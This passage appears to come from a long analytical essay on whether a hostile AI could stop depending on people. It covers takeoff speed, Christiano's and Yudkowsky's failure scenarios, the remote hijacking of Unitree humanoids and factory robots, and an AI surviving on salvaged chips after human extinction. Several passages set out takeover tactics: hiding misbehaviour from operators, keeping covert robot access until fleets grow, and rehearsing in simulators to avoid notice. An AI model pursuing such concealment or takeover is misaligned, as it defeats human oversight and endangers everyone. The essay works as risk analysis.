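| 1 before | 33% | 20% |
| Equal | 100% | 50% |
| 1 after | 300% | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles in the four years before AI matches all human work, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in one year. This economy therefore passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though AI was doing almost nothing at the start of those four years.

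Suppose governments become alarmed after the year of 7% growth. They would then have two years before AI matched human output. If they needed three years to agree on what to do, they would be too late, even though the curve was smooth and the warning was clear.

The example leaves out weak links, which would hold back growth. But they would also make growth a less reliable warning sign. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth could look the same for decades whether or not machines would eventually do everything.

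Self-improving AI could be quicker still. Christiano described a possible sequence in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, every later doubling would fit within a year of the first. A shortage of chips or some other limit would presumably stop this, but until then research would speed up without a jump.

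Forecasts of the speed vary widely. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100, it gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. These figures cover only cognitive work, and replacing electricians and miners could take longer.

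### Seeing the change and welcoming it

A warning sign that is obvious in retrospect may look like good news at the time. Yudkowsky imagines an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids actions its operators would consider bad. He expects the operators to congratulate themselves on having such a good AI, although it may be learning what to hide. He also doubts that a frightening event would produce the response AI safety researchers imagine. He points out that during the Covid pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

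People might also understand the change well and still fail to stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence, even if no AI is plotting against them. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to companies that don't. Because total output rises and people may grow richer through investments or government payments, the economy can look healthy while they lose control of it.

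Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon take over. This could directly affect response time. If young people stop training as grid engineers ten years before machines can run the grid, fewer people will be able to take back control of it.

It may also become harder to understand what the machines are doing. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano observes that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that this work is itself likely to be automated. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything, counting the AIs, would oppose going back.

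### Sudden failure after gradual automation

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how a slow change could end abruptly. He expects AI to spread through companies, governments and armies, and some of the systems to have learned to seek influence. These systems behave well for as long as that helps them keep their influence. Eventually society relies on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together.

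A shock such as a war or a cyberattack might then start the collapse. A few automated systems fail, which puts others in conditions they weren't trained for, and those fail too. Systems that seek influence no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano suggests that military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing obeys it. He expects this to happen before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose control than a straightforward war. He doesn't consider this the most likely future. In his median scenario, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

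Layers of protection may do little against such failures. Dung and Mai examine combining several AI safety techniques so that if one fails, another still works. How much this helps depends on whether the techniques tend to fail in the same circumstances.

Christiano explains how people could suddenly lose control, but that is different from AI no longer needing them. A collapse that stopped power stations and chip plants would also hurt the AI, so his scenario is most dangerous if automation is already extensive.

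### The case for expecting a warning

The strongest reason to expect smooth AI progress to give warning is how weaker AIs would behave. Christiano argues that if some AI could improve itself to world-ending power in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and so would have done it first. By the same reasoning about dependence, we should expect AIs to fail at running power stations or hiding robots long before one succeeds.

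Yudkowsky's point about concealment weakens this argument, because an AI that knew it would fail might not try. But that AI and every AI before it would have to judge their own abilities correctly, and some would probably misjudge them. Cotra also suggests that even a near-term model trying to take over would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this.

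Building machines also takes time. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence contrasts two views of what happens once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. On the slow view, AI cannot improve rapidly until machines have automated the physical industry behind it, so outsiders would see physical changes before AI could fully replace scientists. On the fast view, AI first becomes vastly superhuman through software alone, while physical technology hardly changes, and then AI invents centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. AI's abilities could rise smoothly in both cases, but outsiders could get years of warning from physical changes on the slow view and almost none on the fast view.

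Other AIs might help too. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that people with fairly trustworthy AI would quickly use it to build more trustworthy AI and reverse much of the damage. He could also imagine AI taking over some countries while other countries kept control of their own AI. Christiano added that most plans for tampering with an AI's sensors would involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise.

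This is a good reason to want a smooth takeoff, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, people can study the systems that worry them instead of guessing what they will be like. But rival AIs would offer less protection if similar training had given them the same faults. Institutions would also still have to adapt faster than AI spread.

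### What continuity does imply

If AI progress is continuous, some AI populations will almost manage without people before any fully does. Their abilities should be measurable, and no developer is likely to be far ahead of everyone else for long. But continuity doesn't determine whether the last stage takes ten years or ten weeks.

The loss of dependence would be gradual only if the time AI populations could last without people also grew in small steps. That is more likely if automating the remaining human tasks requires new machines, which factories must build, than if it requires only better software. Outsiders could see the loss happening only if they had the kind of detail about those tasks that Waymo long kept to itself. They would also have to treat the disappearance of those tasks as a danger, even when it was profitable, and act before the machines could do without people.

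The need for new machines is the easiest of these conditions to investigate now. It depends on what the robots already in factories, warehouses and homes could do if somebody else controlled them.

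## Humanoid robots that can be taken over remotely

Security researchers have repeatedly taken control of humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree without touching them. If a hostile AI could do this to enough capable robots, it would not have to build its own workforce where people could see it.

### UniPwn

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the best-known of these flaws on 20 September 2025 and named it UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it affected Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2 robots. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), also credits Konstantin Severov with the discovery. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain "root" access, which would let them run any command on the robot's computer, including one to replace its software.

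Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only rebooted the robot. Makris said an attacker could also plant a hidden program that sent out data and blocked new firmware (the robot's built-in software) without the owner knowing. An infected robot could then scan for others in range and take them over automatically. Bluetooth's range is short, but AHA! points out that an attacker could make a captured robot walk to the next one.

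The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped responding that month. Nine days after the flaw became public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

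It is less clear whether the flaw has since been fixed. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists G1 and H1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as vulnerable. But that was also the newest G1 version AHA! had tested, so the cut-off doesn't prove that later versions are safe. Some indirect evidence suggests a fix. In 2025 one secret key worked on every robot of the affected models, but a researcher who broke into newer G1s over Bluetooth in 2026 needed each robot's own key.

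Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers around the world.

### Reaching the maker's servers

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart and studied its software and network traffic. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the robot kept permanent connections to outside servers and sent them data without its owner's explicit consent. The paper's summary says this data included sound and images. A shorter account, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), is more cautious. The three researchers recorded ten minutes of traffic, which contained data such as battery readings and joint temperatures. Sound and video circulated inside the robot, but they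 could not confirm that either left it.

They also ran an AI agent on the robot's own computer. It mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them. The servers refused an anonymous login, and the researchers chose not to try a more serious attack. Alias makes this agent and recommends similar AI for defence, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. But Unitree's servers are a much more valuable target than any single robot. Unitree advertises continuous software updates over the network for the G1, and anyone who controlled that service might be able to change every connected robot at once.

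In February 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database published a warning that attackers could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them. The problem appeared to affect everything the company then sold. However, a secret takeover of the whole fleet would also require a way to get an altered update onto robots without their owners' knowledge, and nobody had publicly documented one.

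Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics, which suggests that other commercial robots are less secure. Researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws that let strangers control other people's robot vacuum cleaners or hijack a military-style robot dog.

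### The 2026 attack on the G1

In August 2026, after about three months of work, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain full control of the G1. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, puts the price of the roughly 90-pound robot at $20,000. Paganini also reports that, according to Laflamme, an attacker could spy through its cameras and microphones, tamper with how it perceives and moves, switch off its collision detection, or walk it off the owner's premises.

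Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could attack another, although he tested this with only two robots in the same room. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report on his work, adds that he reproduced the flaws on four robots running firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

Unitree handled this report much better. Within about two months it had fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service, and it paid a $5,000 bounty. It has also prepared patches for most of the faults in the robots themselves, but as of early September it was unclear whether owners could install them.

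An attacker could also corrupt the AI model that plans a robot's actions. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports that researchers at Binghamton University did this to a wheeled robot. When its instructions contained a trigger word, it used its plastic knife on a model hand instead of an apple.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, and none of them involved getting useful work out of a captured fleet.

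### How many humanoids there are

The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoid robots installed worldwide in 2025 (Mreža, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, in Croatian). It counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*).

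Other counts differ widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives an estimate of 19,100 for the same six months from another firm, Smart Analytics Global. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The highest count is more than 50% higher than the lowest, and this disagreement makes the fleet harder to track.

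Counterpoint's two figures add up to 38,000 robots by the middle of 2026. Allowing for some older ones, 40,000 is a reasonable round number. Unitree made about 11,000 of them, based on Counterpoint's estimates of the company's 2025 share and 2026 shipments.

Many of these robots may not be doing ordinary work. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, but "commercial" is a broad category. Counterpoint expects service and industrial jobs to overtake entertainment, research and the production of training data over the next five years, which implies that they haven't done so yet.

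### Bodies or software

A robot taken over remotely is useful only if it can do the work required. Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming the software that controls them, as she does for the long delay in self-driving cars. If she is right, an AI that learned to control these robots well would already have tens of thousands of them to use.

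Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, he says, because it is just physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He also suspects that living tissue may always have some advantage over steel and plastic, since a cut finger heals.

Clara Collier, who interviewed them, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that developers lack the data to train robots on because they don't yet have sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity. Others reply that robots can use different senses. Self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the weaknesses of their cameras, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

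Brooks's argument would be a problem for an AI relying on captured robots, because a software update can't add a sensor. But it's unclear how much skilled work needs such fine touch. Power-line workers, for example, do some of their job in thick insulating gloves. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. A hostile AI's robots would have to use the existing knobs until they could replace them.

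One way to test these explanations would be to have a skilled person operate a humanoid remotely. If the person could repair a power line using only the robot's cameras and hands, its body would be good enough for that job, and it might need only better software. If the person couldn't, the robot would probably need better hardware.

Better software could reach a whole fleet of humanoid robots in one update. According to Mreža, the robot maker Leju already trains and upgrades its robots' skills through the cloud, and UBTech's robots can learn skills from one another. One obstacle is computing power. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied has 8 gigabytes of memory on its main processor board, about as much as a phone. A much more capable controller might have to run in a data centre, in which case the robots would stop working whenever they lost their connection.

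### What a captured fleet could do

Even a skilled robot has to recharge and will break down. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. He meant these figures as an illustration, not as measurements of robots on sale, but figures like these are enough for a rough calculation.

Suppose that an AI captures all 40,000 humanoids, which no published flaw would allow. Each robot works for two hours and then charges for two, so it can work 12 hours a day. It also spends five days under repair for every five days in service, which leaves half the fleet available at any time. Together the robots provide

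40,000 × 12 × 0.5 = 240,000 hours of work a day.

A person with a 40-hour week averages about 5.7 hours of work a day, counting weekends, so the fleet could replace about 42,000 full-time workers if the robots were as fast and skilled as people. The table also shows the result if the robots did only a quarter as much work per hour, and if the AI captured only Unitree's robots.

| | All humanoids | Unitree's humanoids |
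|---|---:|---:|
| Robots captured | 40,000 | 11,000 |
| Hours of work a day, after charging | 480,000 | 132,000 |
| Hours left after breakdowns | 240,000 | 66,000 |
| Workers replaced, at human output | 42,000 | 11,600 |
| Workers replaced, at a quarter of human output | 10,500 | 2,900 |

If a large country needed 100,000 people to repair its power lines, the world's 42,000 humanoids together could replace fewer than half of them, even if each did as much work as a person. At a quarter of that output, they could replace about a tenth. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Even if it needed only 10 million, the number of humanoids would be 0.4% of that.

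The robots would also have to get to where the work is, since a humanoid in a Shanghai laboratory can't repair a power line in Texas.

These figures are also generous because they assume that somebody repairs the robots. If nobody did, and a robot worked for an average of five days before failing, with the same risk of failure every day, only about 100 of the 40,000 would still be working after a month. With an average of 100 days, nearly 30,000 would still be working after a month, but only about 1,000 after a year. The robots might repair each other with parts from broken ones, but that would require dexterity that Lee doubts they have.

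So an AI that took over today's humanoids would still depend on people for almost everything. People could also stop the takeover fairly easily once they noticed it. If they cut the power to the chargers, robots with a two-hour battery would stop within two hours.

### What a larger fleet would change

An AI that understood this would have little reason to reveal itself now. It might do better to hide its access until people had bought more robots, although a routine update could remove that access first.

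The fleet may grow quickly. Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 that year, rising to half a million a year by 2030. If shipments grew at a steady rate in between, companies would have shipped about 1.1 million humanoids by the end of 2030. Under the same assumptions about charging and repairs, those robots could replace about 1.2 million workers if they matched human output per hour. If better batteries and joints let them work 20 hours a day with only 5% under repair, the same robots could replace about 3.7 million.

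That is still well short of tens of millions of workers, but other automation may have reduced the number needed by then. Lee accepts that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. A million robots could also staff a trade the size of power-line repair many times over. If that trade were the only frequent work that still needed people, staffing it with robots could let an AI population run unattended for much longer.

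Outsiders would see the fleet growing for years but would probably regard it as a successful industry. They might not see the software that made the robots competent, or the hidden access that let an AI take control of them, so they could have very little time to respond. Nearly five months after researchers first contacted Unitree about the UniPwn flaw, the company's updates still had not fixed it.

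## Factory robots and automated plants: how far outsiders can reprogram them

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at a record 5 million, about 125 times the number of humanoids. Companies bought these machines for ordinary reasons, and most already do useful work. If an AI could take them over and give them new jobs, it would gain an industrial base without anyone having seen it build one.

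### Where the robots are

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the total in use grew by 9%. At that rate it would double in about eight years. China accounted for 59% of the new robots.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
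| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

China also has the most industrial robots already in place, around 2 million according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Japan had 450,500 in 2024, according to The Robot Report. About two-fifths of the world's industrial robots are in China, and the Chinese government could inspect them or order their owners to switch them off.

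The robots are also concentrated in a few industries. Electronics and car makers bought almost half of the robots installed in 2024, and metal and machinery firms bought another 16%, according to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Mines and power grids, which an AI population would need, are too small a market to have their own categories. *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, breaks down new robots by task: 59% handle materials or tend other machines, and 16% weld or solder.

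### How an industrial robot works

Most industrial robots are single arms. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that all the large manufacturers share. The arm has several joints and ends in a tool, such as a gripper, cutter or welder. A cabinet beside the arm, called the controller, holds the computers that run it.

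A programmer gives the controller a list of steps, such as "move here, close the gripper, move there". The main computer works out a path for the arm. A second computer turns that path into motor signals, reads each joint's position and corrects any error. A separate safety board stops the arm if someone presses the emergency button. On the robot in the study, that board was mostly fixed circuits and relays that users could not reprogram.

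Programmers often teach a robot arm by steering it to each position with a handheld unit like a heavy tablet while the controller records the positions. They can also write and test a program on a simulated robot, then load it onto the real one.

A robot arm that replays recorded positions will go to the same place whether or not a part is there. So factories use fixtures, which are clamps and supports that hold every part in exactly the expected position. Cameras can make the arm more adaptable, but many production lines still rely on parts arriving where they should.

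A factory robot's arm usually works inside a cage that keeps people out, and a network connects its controller to the rest of the plant. One large car factory linked all 259 of its robots to central control and monitoring systems. Robot manufacturers may also have their own connection to a robot to monitor and maintain it remotely.

### The 2017 study

Quarta, Pogliani and their colleagues at the university Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro wanted to know what an attacker could do to a typical industrial robot. They set up a small arm made by ABB, one of the largest robot manufacturers, and looked for weaknesses in its controller. The arm could lift 6 kilograms and cost about $75,000, including its controller, cage, cabling, air supply and installation.

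Quarta and colleagues found flaws that let a remote attacker take complete control of an ABB robot's computers. They used this access to show that an attacker could make the arm inaccurate and bypass safety measures. ABB fixed most of the flaws after the researchers reported them. The researchers caution that other manufacturers' controllers, though similar in design, don't necessarily have the same flaws.

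They also spent about two weeks searching public scanning services for robots from the leading manufacturers that anyone could reach from the internet through one kind of connection. They found 28, a tiny fraction of the roughly two million robots in factories at the time. SecurityWeek reports that the same research also found more than 80,000 industrial routers, which connect factory equipment to outside networks, but most of these were probably not connected to a robot.

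The 28 robots are a poor guide to how many an attacker could reach, because the search covered only robots directly exposed to the internet. An attacker could also come in through an office computer, a router or the manufacturer's maintenance connection. The researchers also surveyed robot users, and 30% said they had robots accessible from the internet, but only 20 people replied.

Security flaws in factories can last a long time. Installing an update may mean stopping production, and a manager at the robot maker Fanuc estimated that an unplanned stop could cost as much as $20,000 a minute in lost profit. Trend Micro's *Industrial Router Risks in the Industry 4.0 Ecosystem* reports that, according to router manufacturers, customers often failed to install updates. Several manufacturers were moving their devices behind a central management service, which makes each device harder to find.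 But anyone who broke into the service might reach many factories, just as someone who broke into Unitree's update servers might reach its whole fleet.

### Exposed equipment since then

More recent surveys cover industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, power substations, production lines and the heating in large buildings. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) found about 170,000 of them reachable from the internet each month for most of 2025. Umbelino's employer, the security company Bitsight, had expected the number to pass 200,000 that year, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 for early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. The two companies probably count different things, but neither found a large fall.

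The two surveys show how slowly industry fixes well-known security holes, although neither counts robots and much of the equipment belongs to buildings and utilities. Some of the hardware stays in service for 20 to 30 years and uses communication protocols that never check who is sending a command. Umbelino adds that the contractors who install it tend to repeat the same setup everywhere, so an attack developed for one site may work at many others.

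Warning the owners is also difficult, because about 70% of the systems Censys found use consumer or mobile networks, where a researcher may be able to identify only the phone company. In July 2026, American authorities warned that attackers were getting into exposed controllers at water systems, locking out the operators and disconnecting the equipment. Some places had to tell residents to boil their water, and staff ran the systems by hand for long periods, which was possible because the utilities still employed people who knew how.

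AI systems are getting better at this kind of attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two simulated attacks against small networks with no active defenders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the one targeting an industrial control system. AISI had reported a month earlier that a previous version could not complete that attack.

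It therefore seems unsafe to assume that ordinary factory security would keep out a very capable AI.

### Breaking in and making something

The 2017 study gives four examples of attackers' goals: putting defects into products, damaging machines or injuring people, halting production, and stealing information. A hostile AI trying to end its dependence on people would instead need the factory to make something useful, probably something the factory had never made before.

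Suppose an AI takes over a group of robots that weld car doors and wants them to make casings for robot arms. It might write the new program in minutes and test it in a simulator. But the grippers and fixtures are made for doors, so the AI needs new ones, and something has to bolt them in place. The controller needs the weight and balance of the new tools and parts, because these affect how the arm moves. Sheet metal of the right size has to arrive and be loaded onto the line. The first few casings will probably be wrong, so somebody has to measure them, find out why and adjust the equipment.

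After that, the line has to keep running. Parts jam, tools wear out and sensors get dirty. Even if these problems are rare for any one robot, they can be frequent across a factory. If a line has 50 robots, each stops once every 1,000 hours, and any stop halts the whole line until a person clears it, the line will stop about every 20 hours. To have an even chance of running for 30 days without help, each robot would have to average almost six years between stops.

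Real factories do better than this, because they keep spare parts between stations and have duplicate machines that can carry on when one fails. But these have to be in place before the staff disappear. If an AI seized an ordinary car plant, the plant might run for less than a day without staff, even though robots did nearly all of the welding.

### Fanuc's unattended factories

"Lights-out" factories are designed to run without staff, so they can operate in the dark. The best known belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese company that uses its own robots to help make robots.

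According to the trade publication Industrial Automation India, Fanuc's production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, though people still maintain and program the lines and supervise the robots. Fanuc reports that robots carry out every step in assembling servo amplifiers, which supply power to a robot's motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing the finished product. New robots move automatically to a test area and are tested automatically before they leave the factory. But in another plant, collaborative robots assemble spindles for machine tools "alongside human workers".

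Moving materials may be as important as the robots. *Direct input and output system* describes equipment the engineer Tetsuro Mori created for this, and criticizes most reports on Fanuc's unattended manufacturing for omitting it. Without such equipment, somebody would have to bring each robot its parts, like the worker with the box in Lee's example.

Thirty days is much longer than Waymo's taxis could last without their depot staff, but it is a maximum for particular production lines, with materials ready and electricity coming in from outside. Fanuc's lines would still stop if bearings or circuit boards ran out, or if a machine broke in a way the robots couldn't repair. In the earlier example of an AI population with four human tasks, this is like automating the daily task while people still do the monthly one.

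Fanuc's lines also make products that the company designed them to make. For an AI trying to use other people's factories, it would matter more whether machines could switch to a new product by themselves. Fanuc has automated a little of that work. The company says that machines in the machining factory it opened in 2024 change the jaws that hold metal in its lathes, which is part of setting up for a different piece. Choosing from a set of ready-made jaws is easier than designing and installing a new fixture, but it is a step in that direction.

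### Switching to ventilators in 2020

The Covid pandemic showed how quickly people can switch a factory to a new product in an emergency. In March 2020, General Motors agreed to help Ventec, a small medical company, make ventilators at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. They delivered the first ones about a month later and had made 30,000 by about the start of September.

That is very fast for a car company making medical equipment. GM's advantages included a finished design from Ventec, suppliers who could make hundreds of different parts at short notice, and strong government support. Roughly 1,000 workers assembled the ventilators, largely by hand. If all of them worked 40 hours a week for the 20 weeks of production, each ventilator took about 27 hours of work.

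GM avoided the need to retool robots by relying on people, who can handle new parts without new grippers. A worker can learn to assemble an unfamiliar device in a few days and can notice if a part doesn't fit. An AI that had killed or lost its human workforce would have to replace this flexibility.

However, the plant in this example switched from making car electronics to making ventilators in about a month, and people who had never made a ventilator did most of the planning. An AI that could plan much faster might retool a factory sooner, if people were still willing to do the physical work. It could pay them to install equipment that would later let the factory run without them, and they would have no particular reason to refuse a normal engineering contract.

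### Designing around the machines at hand

Pessimists can reasonably reply that a hostile AI could do without the missing grippers and fixtures by designing a product that its captured machines could make. Engineers design a factory around a product to make it cheaply, so an AI that didn't need to keep costs down could work the other way round. The result might be heavy, ugly and inefficient but still good enough.

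Some factories could also make much of what they lacked. A large share of industrial robots load and unload other machines, including machine tools that cut metal into whatever shape a program specifies. An AI in charge of a machining plant could cut new grippers and fixtures, use those to make better ones, and so on. IFR says AI and machine vision are making robots more capable, while easier programming and installation make them less expensive to use. IFR represents robot sellers and may be optimistic, but if it is right, each year's new robots will be easier to put to other uses.

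Humanoid robots could replace some of the people who tend industrial robots. If every industrial robot needed ten minutes of hands-on help a day, to change a gripper or clear a jam, five million of them would need about 830,000 hours a day. Under the earlier assumptions, the world's 40,000 humanoids could provide 240,000 hours a day, enough to tend 1.4 million industrial robots if the humanoids worked as well as people and somebody kept them in repair. If they did only a quarter as much work per hour, they could still tend 360,000.

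This result is much more worrying than the one for humanoids alone, because the humanoids would only be adding the last 1% of the work to machines that already did the rest. A hostile AI would also need only enough factories to form one complete production chain. But the ten-minute figure is a guess, and few of the humanoids are in the right factories. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power lines and delivery trucks. Chip plants are a separate problem because they are far harder to run than a machining shop.

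There is little direct evidence yet that an AI could do this kind of redesign. It can already practise part of the work in simulators, which show whether a robot arm can reach a part or will hit something on the way. Practising in simulation weakens AI Impacts' argument that an AI would have to reveal itself by testing its skills. But an AI won't learn to deal with a worn bearing or slightly bent sheet metal from a simulator that leaves them out.

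A fair test would give an AI control of a working factory and ask it for a product the factory had never made. People would do only the physical jobs that the AI could not get a machine to do, and would record each one. The most useful results would be how long the changeover took, how many jobs people still had to do, and how long the line then ran before it needed human help again. If the number of jobs fell close to zero in several different kinds of factory, the pessimists' reply would look very strong. Success in one highly automated plant like Fanuc's would be much weaker evidence, because engineers had already spent years removing human work from it.

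Companies may produce this evidence without meaning to. A factory that can switch products by itself would be very valuable, especially to firms that make small batches for many customers, so they would have good reason to let an AI run the changeovers. But as with Waymo's taxis, outsiders might never learn how often a person still had to step in.

For now, workers would probably notice a factory takeover quite soon. They would see unfamiliar parts coming down the line, and they could stop the robots or cut the power. That protection depends on somebody being there to look. If a line runs unattended for 30 days, a takeover could go unnoticed for that long.

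## Running on leftover computers until new chips can be made

A hostile AI would need to take over factories quickly only if it was about to run out of working hardware. Existing chips would still work after the people who made them were gone. Some writers on LessWrong think these chips could keep an AI running for decades, which might be long enough for it to learn the work it still needed people for. Others think the electricity would fail long before the chips did.

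### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

One of the fullest versions of this argument is in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The post discusses a scenario in which a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

A critic in the comments accepted such an AI for the sake of argument, but doubted that it could manage without people. The critic wrote that robots, chips and solar cells depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months if it collapsed. The AI would then have little computing power and few easy-to-reach resources. The critic guessed that the AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

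Byrnes replied with a deliberately small example in which everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another.

Byrnes questioned whether an AI's equipment would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and graphics chips reportedly last for decades. An AI that couldn't replace its chips would presumably keep them clean and well below their normal temperature. It could find usable chips in ordinary houses and many more in data centres. As for robots, students have built clumsy, fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

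The critic answered that the power grid would collapse within days and leave the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. The critic's evidence was two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The critic had missed this, and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

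That is a large concession, but it depends on how much hardware the AI needs. Byrnes expects a future AI to match a human mind using roughly one chip. He acknowledges that some people think controlling robots in real time will always take 10,000 or more high-quality chips per robot. If they are right, his two robots would need at least 20,000 working chips before they could salvage anything, and the AI would have to start in a large data centre with its power and cooling intact.

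Powering even one chip is harder than the example suggests. A leading AI chip can draw about 700 watts. A rooftop panel might produce 400 watts in full sun, but only about 70 on average, counting nights and clouds, so each chip would need about ten panels, plus batteries, to run around the clock. Many home solar systems also switch off when the grid fails. Byrnes thinks a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels, and that the AI in his scenario could do the same.

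Another objection is that the robot population might die out instead of growing. A commenter in a separate LessWrong discussion suspected that each robot built from salvaged parts would be less precise and less reliable than the one that built it, and that the work would wear out the builder. Starting with a thousand factory-made robots would be much safer than starting with two, because the population could survive many accidents.

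### A planet full of spare parts

A different LessWrong exchange began with a claim close to AI Impacts' argument, that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI because the electricity would soon fail. Another commenter objected that the AI would inherit everything people had made and would have no human customers to supply. The commenter argued that it could take control of internet-connected equipment, stockpile energy beforehand and shut down most of the grid in an orderly way while keeping the parts it needed, and that this would have to work in only one place in the world.

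The same commenter thought chips would keep working for several decades, especially if unused, and that even after a century billions of processors might work with mild repairs. Millions of new ones would be in warehouses or in transit on the day people disappeared.

The person who made the original claim agreed that the power might last for months. But they thought that even with 10,000 robots of their choice, they would struggle to survive for more than a few years and eventually make more chips. The reply was that "eventually" could mean centuries, because the AI would already have so many chips.

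Someone else thought the AI might not need long anyway. By the time AI was capable of killing everyone, its software would probably be improving faster than ever, so it might be only weeks or months from being able to design whatever robots or other machines it lacked. A sceptic answered that the AI would need enough robots to run the chip plants and the industries that supply them with ultra-pure water and silicon, or else some other way to make computing hardware.

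None of these people thought that killing everyone early would be an AI's ideal plan. The commenter who defended the possibility compared it to chemotherapy, which nobody would choose if they could avoid having cancer. An AI might kill everyone early if it expected people to shut it down or build a rival.

### What failure records suggest

Nobody has left an AI data centre alone for decades, but there are some records of how computers fail.

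In 2018, Microsoft tested a sealed data centre called Project Natick by sinking a steel cylinder of servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland and leaving it untouched for about two years. The cylinder contained dry nitrogen, and seawater carried away the heat. Microsoft reported that 6 of the 855 servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. Its engineers suspected that the underwater servers did better because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump into them.

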